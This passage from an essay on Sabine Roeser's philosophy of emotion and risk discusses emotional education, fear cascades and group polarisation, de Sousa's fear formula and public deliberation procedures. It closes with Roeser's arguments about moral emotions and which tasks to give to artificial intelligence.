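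Roeser concedes in her 2020 reply that art can be "fallible, manipulated and distorted". She proposes that people look at artworks from several perspectives, in settings where they can reflect on the work and their own reactions. She also wants schools and universities to teach emotional education throughout the curriculum, including in medicine, economics and engineering. Steinert had suggested night schools and virtual reality, and mentioned a Stanford scenario in which people experience becoming homeless. The Stanford researchers reported a lasting increase in empathy towards homeless people.

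The Stanford example shows both the promise of such training and Steinert's worry about it. People may come to care more about whoever the designer chooses to show them, and a designer could just as easily choose the victims of a crime by immigrants. Roeser's demand for several perspectives is the right response, but it leaves the teacher to decide which perspectives to include. Education is also too slow to help a town that is frightened now, though it might produce citizens who are harder to frighten in twenty years.

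### Panic

Fear can spread without anyone planning it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, partly in work with the economist Timur Kuran, describes availability cascades, in which people talk about a danger after a vivid accident and others take their concern as evidence that it is serious. Each retelling makes the accident easier to remember, so another one seems more likely. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Sunstein also writes about group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme after discussing something together. They mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they want one another's approval.

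A classic experiment by Muzafer Sherif, which Buck and Davis use to explain the diving habit, shows how long such influence can last. A stationary light in a dark room seems to move, and Sherif asked people in groups of three to estimate how far. One member had instructions to give extreme estimates, and the other two began to do the same. Sherif then replaced the members one at a time. The extreme estimates continued through many replacements, long after the person who started them had left. An exaggerated fear could presumably survive in the same way.

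De Sousa gives a formula for how fear can grow within one person. Fear is unpleasant, so being afraid is itself a harm, which the person adds to the harm he fears. If D is the expected harm, as in the conventional definition of risk, and F is the fear, the formula comes to:

F(next moment) = D + F(now)

If D, the expected harm, stays at 10 and the fear starts at 10, the fear rises to 20, then 30, and keeps rising although the danger has not changed. De Sousa offers this as a picture of "a panic that feeds on itself". Taken literally, this implies that every fear grows for ever, which is plainly false. A more realistic version would carry over only part of the earlier fear. If half carries over, the fear levels off at 20, twice the expected harm. If nine tenths carries over, it levels off at 100. The important question for public debate is whether a discussion increases or reduces the fraction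 carried over.

In her introduction to the collection, Roeser summarises de Sousa as saying that biased emotions about nuclear technology, genetically modified food and nanotechnology reinforce each other. In the chapter itself, he suggests that the mere possibility of a nuclear accident can make people value their present lives less, so that they count the danger twice. On nanotechnology, he cites studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which new information tended to reinforce the attitudes that people's ideology would predict, so facts may not calm a frightened or divided public.

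Sunstein's and de Sousa's arguments suggest how the procedure that Roeser and Pesch published in 2016 might go wrong, although neither was writing about it. The procedure invites people to voice their fears and tell stories about them, and vivid stories drive cascades. It also asks experts to hold back. Roeser and Pesch think that a biased opinion is corrected more forcefully when other members of the audience object to it. This is plausible if members of the audience disagree with each other, but if they all came because they were already frightened, they are more likely to confirm each other's fears.

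Other parts of the procedure could slow a panic. Asking people to say under what conditions they would worry less makes them turn a general dread into something others can check. Hearing from someone who wants the technology disrupts the agreement that polarisation depends on. Telling people instead that their fears are irrational can make matters worse. Roeser and Pesch point out that people who already distrust the authorities may take this as a sign that their distrust was justified.

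So the result probably depends on who takes part. Roeser and Pesch want to include all relevant stakeholders, but none of their eight considerations is a rule for choosing participants. Organisers could select residents at random, as they often do for citizens' juries, and have everyone write down a view before hearing the others. These changes would fit Roeser's warning that agreement can hide shared errors.

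De Sousa would go further. He divides policy making into discovering what matters, justifying a decision and motivating people to act on it, and he wants emotions in every stage except justification. Roeser could accept this for estimating the size of a danger, which she leaves to science anyway. She would reject it for weighing values such as safety and consent, because she thinks people need emotions to do that well. During a panic, a sensible compromise would be to estimate the danger separately, before the group discusses whether it is acceptable.

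Roeser and Steinert acknowledge in their 2023 chapter that trolls on social media exploit other users' emotions, and that platforms reward emotional content and use artificial intelligence to promote it. They think these designs favour poorly considered emotions over reflective ones such as compassion. They consider whether emotional deliberation might work only offline, but conclude that designers could adapt social media for it, for example by giving users feedback as they type a possibly hurtful message. Such feedback might reduce abuse, but it would do little against a cascade, which can consist entirely of polite and sincere warnings.

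### Whether the public is needed for moral insight

Roeser wants laypeople to take part in decisions about risk partly because their emotions draw attention to values that experts miss. Hayenhjelm objects that a single, very competent person with the right emotional and rational capacities could supply the same insight. She finds democratic reasons more convincing, because a decision about a risk is legitimate only if the people it affects have a part in it.

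Roeser agrees that one person could in theory grasp the moral truths. In practice, she says, everyone needs other people's perspectives, and people in different positions notice different things. She accepts the democratic reasons too, and says she focuses on moral insight because others usually overlook it.

A case in Roeser's 2010 collection supports both sides. The ethicist Simone van der Burg joined engineers who were developing a device to measure the blood sugar of people with diabetes without pricking the skin. She realised it would probably not work properly on dark skin, and the engineers were less concerned about this than she was. One attentive person was enough to see the problem, as Hayenhjelm would expect. But she noticed it only after studying the background literature, and a group of patients that included people with dark skin might well have raised it at the first meeting.

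Roeser is right that the two reasons are compatible, but they can have different practical implications. If laypeople take part for the sake of insight, the organisers need a varied group and can stop once nobody raises anything new. They might also discount the views of people in a panic. If people take part because the decision affects them, they have a claim to be heard even when they are mistaken and add nothing new. Hayenhjelm's reason is therefore the safer foundation, because it holds even if the public's emotions are unreliable. But it does not explain why anyone should ask people about their emotions, so Roeser still needs the argument from insight.

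### Artificial intelligence

In a 2021 lecture, *Moral Emotions and the Promises and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Roeser gave two reasons for including emotions in decisions about AI. The first is her general argument that moral emotions help people assess matters such as fairness, dignity and responsibility. The second is that human emotions "presumably by definition" outperform AI in ethical sensitivity and imagination, because these capacities depend on having a body and living among other people. She concluded that society should deliberate about which tasks to give to machines and which to reserve for humans.

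The second reason is weaker. If ethical sensitivity includes feeling something, a machine without feelings lacks it by definition. Such a machine might still detect that a company's hiring rules are unfair, and only testing could show whether it does so as reliably as a person. Roeser would have a stronger case for tasks where the feeling itself matters to people. A dying patient may want a nurse who feels compassion, however good a machine's decisions are.
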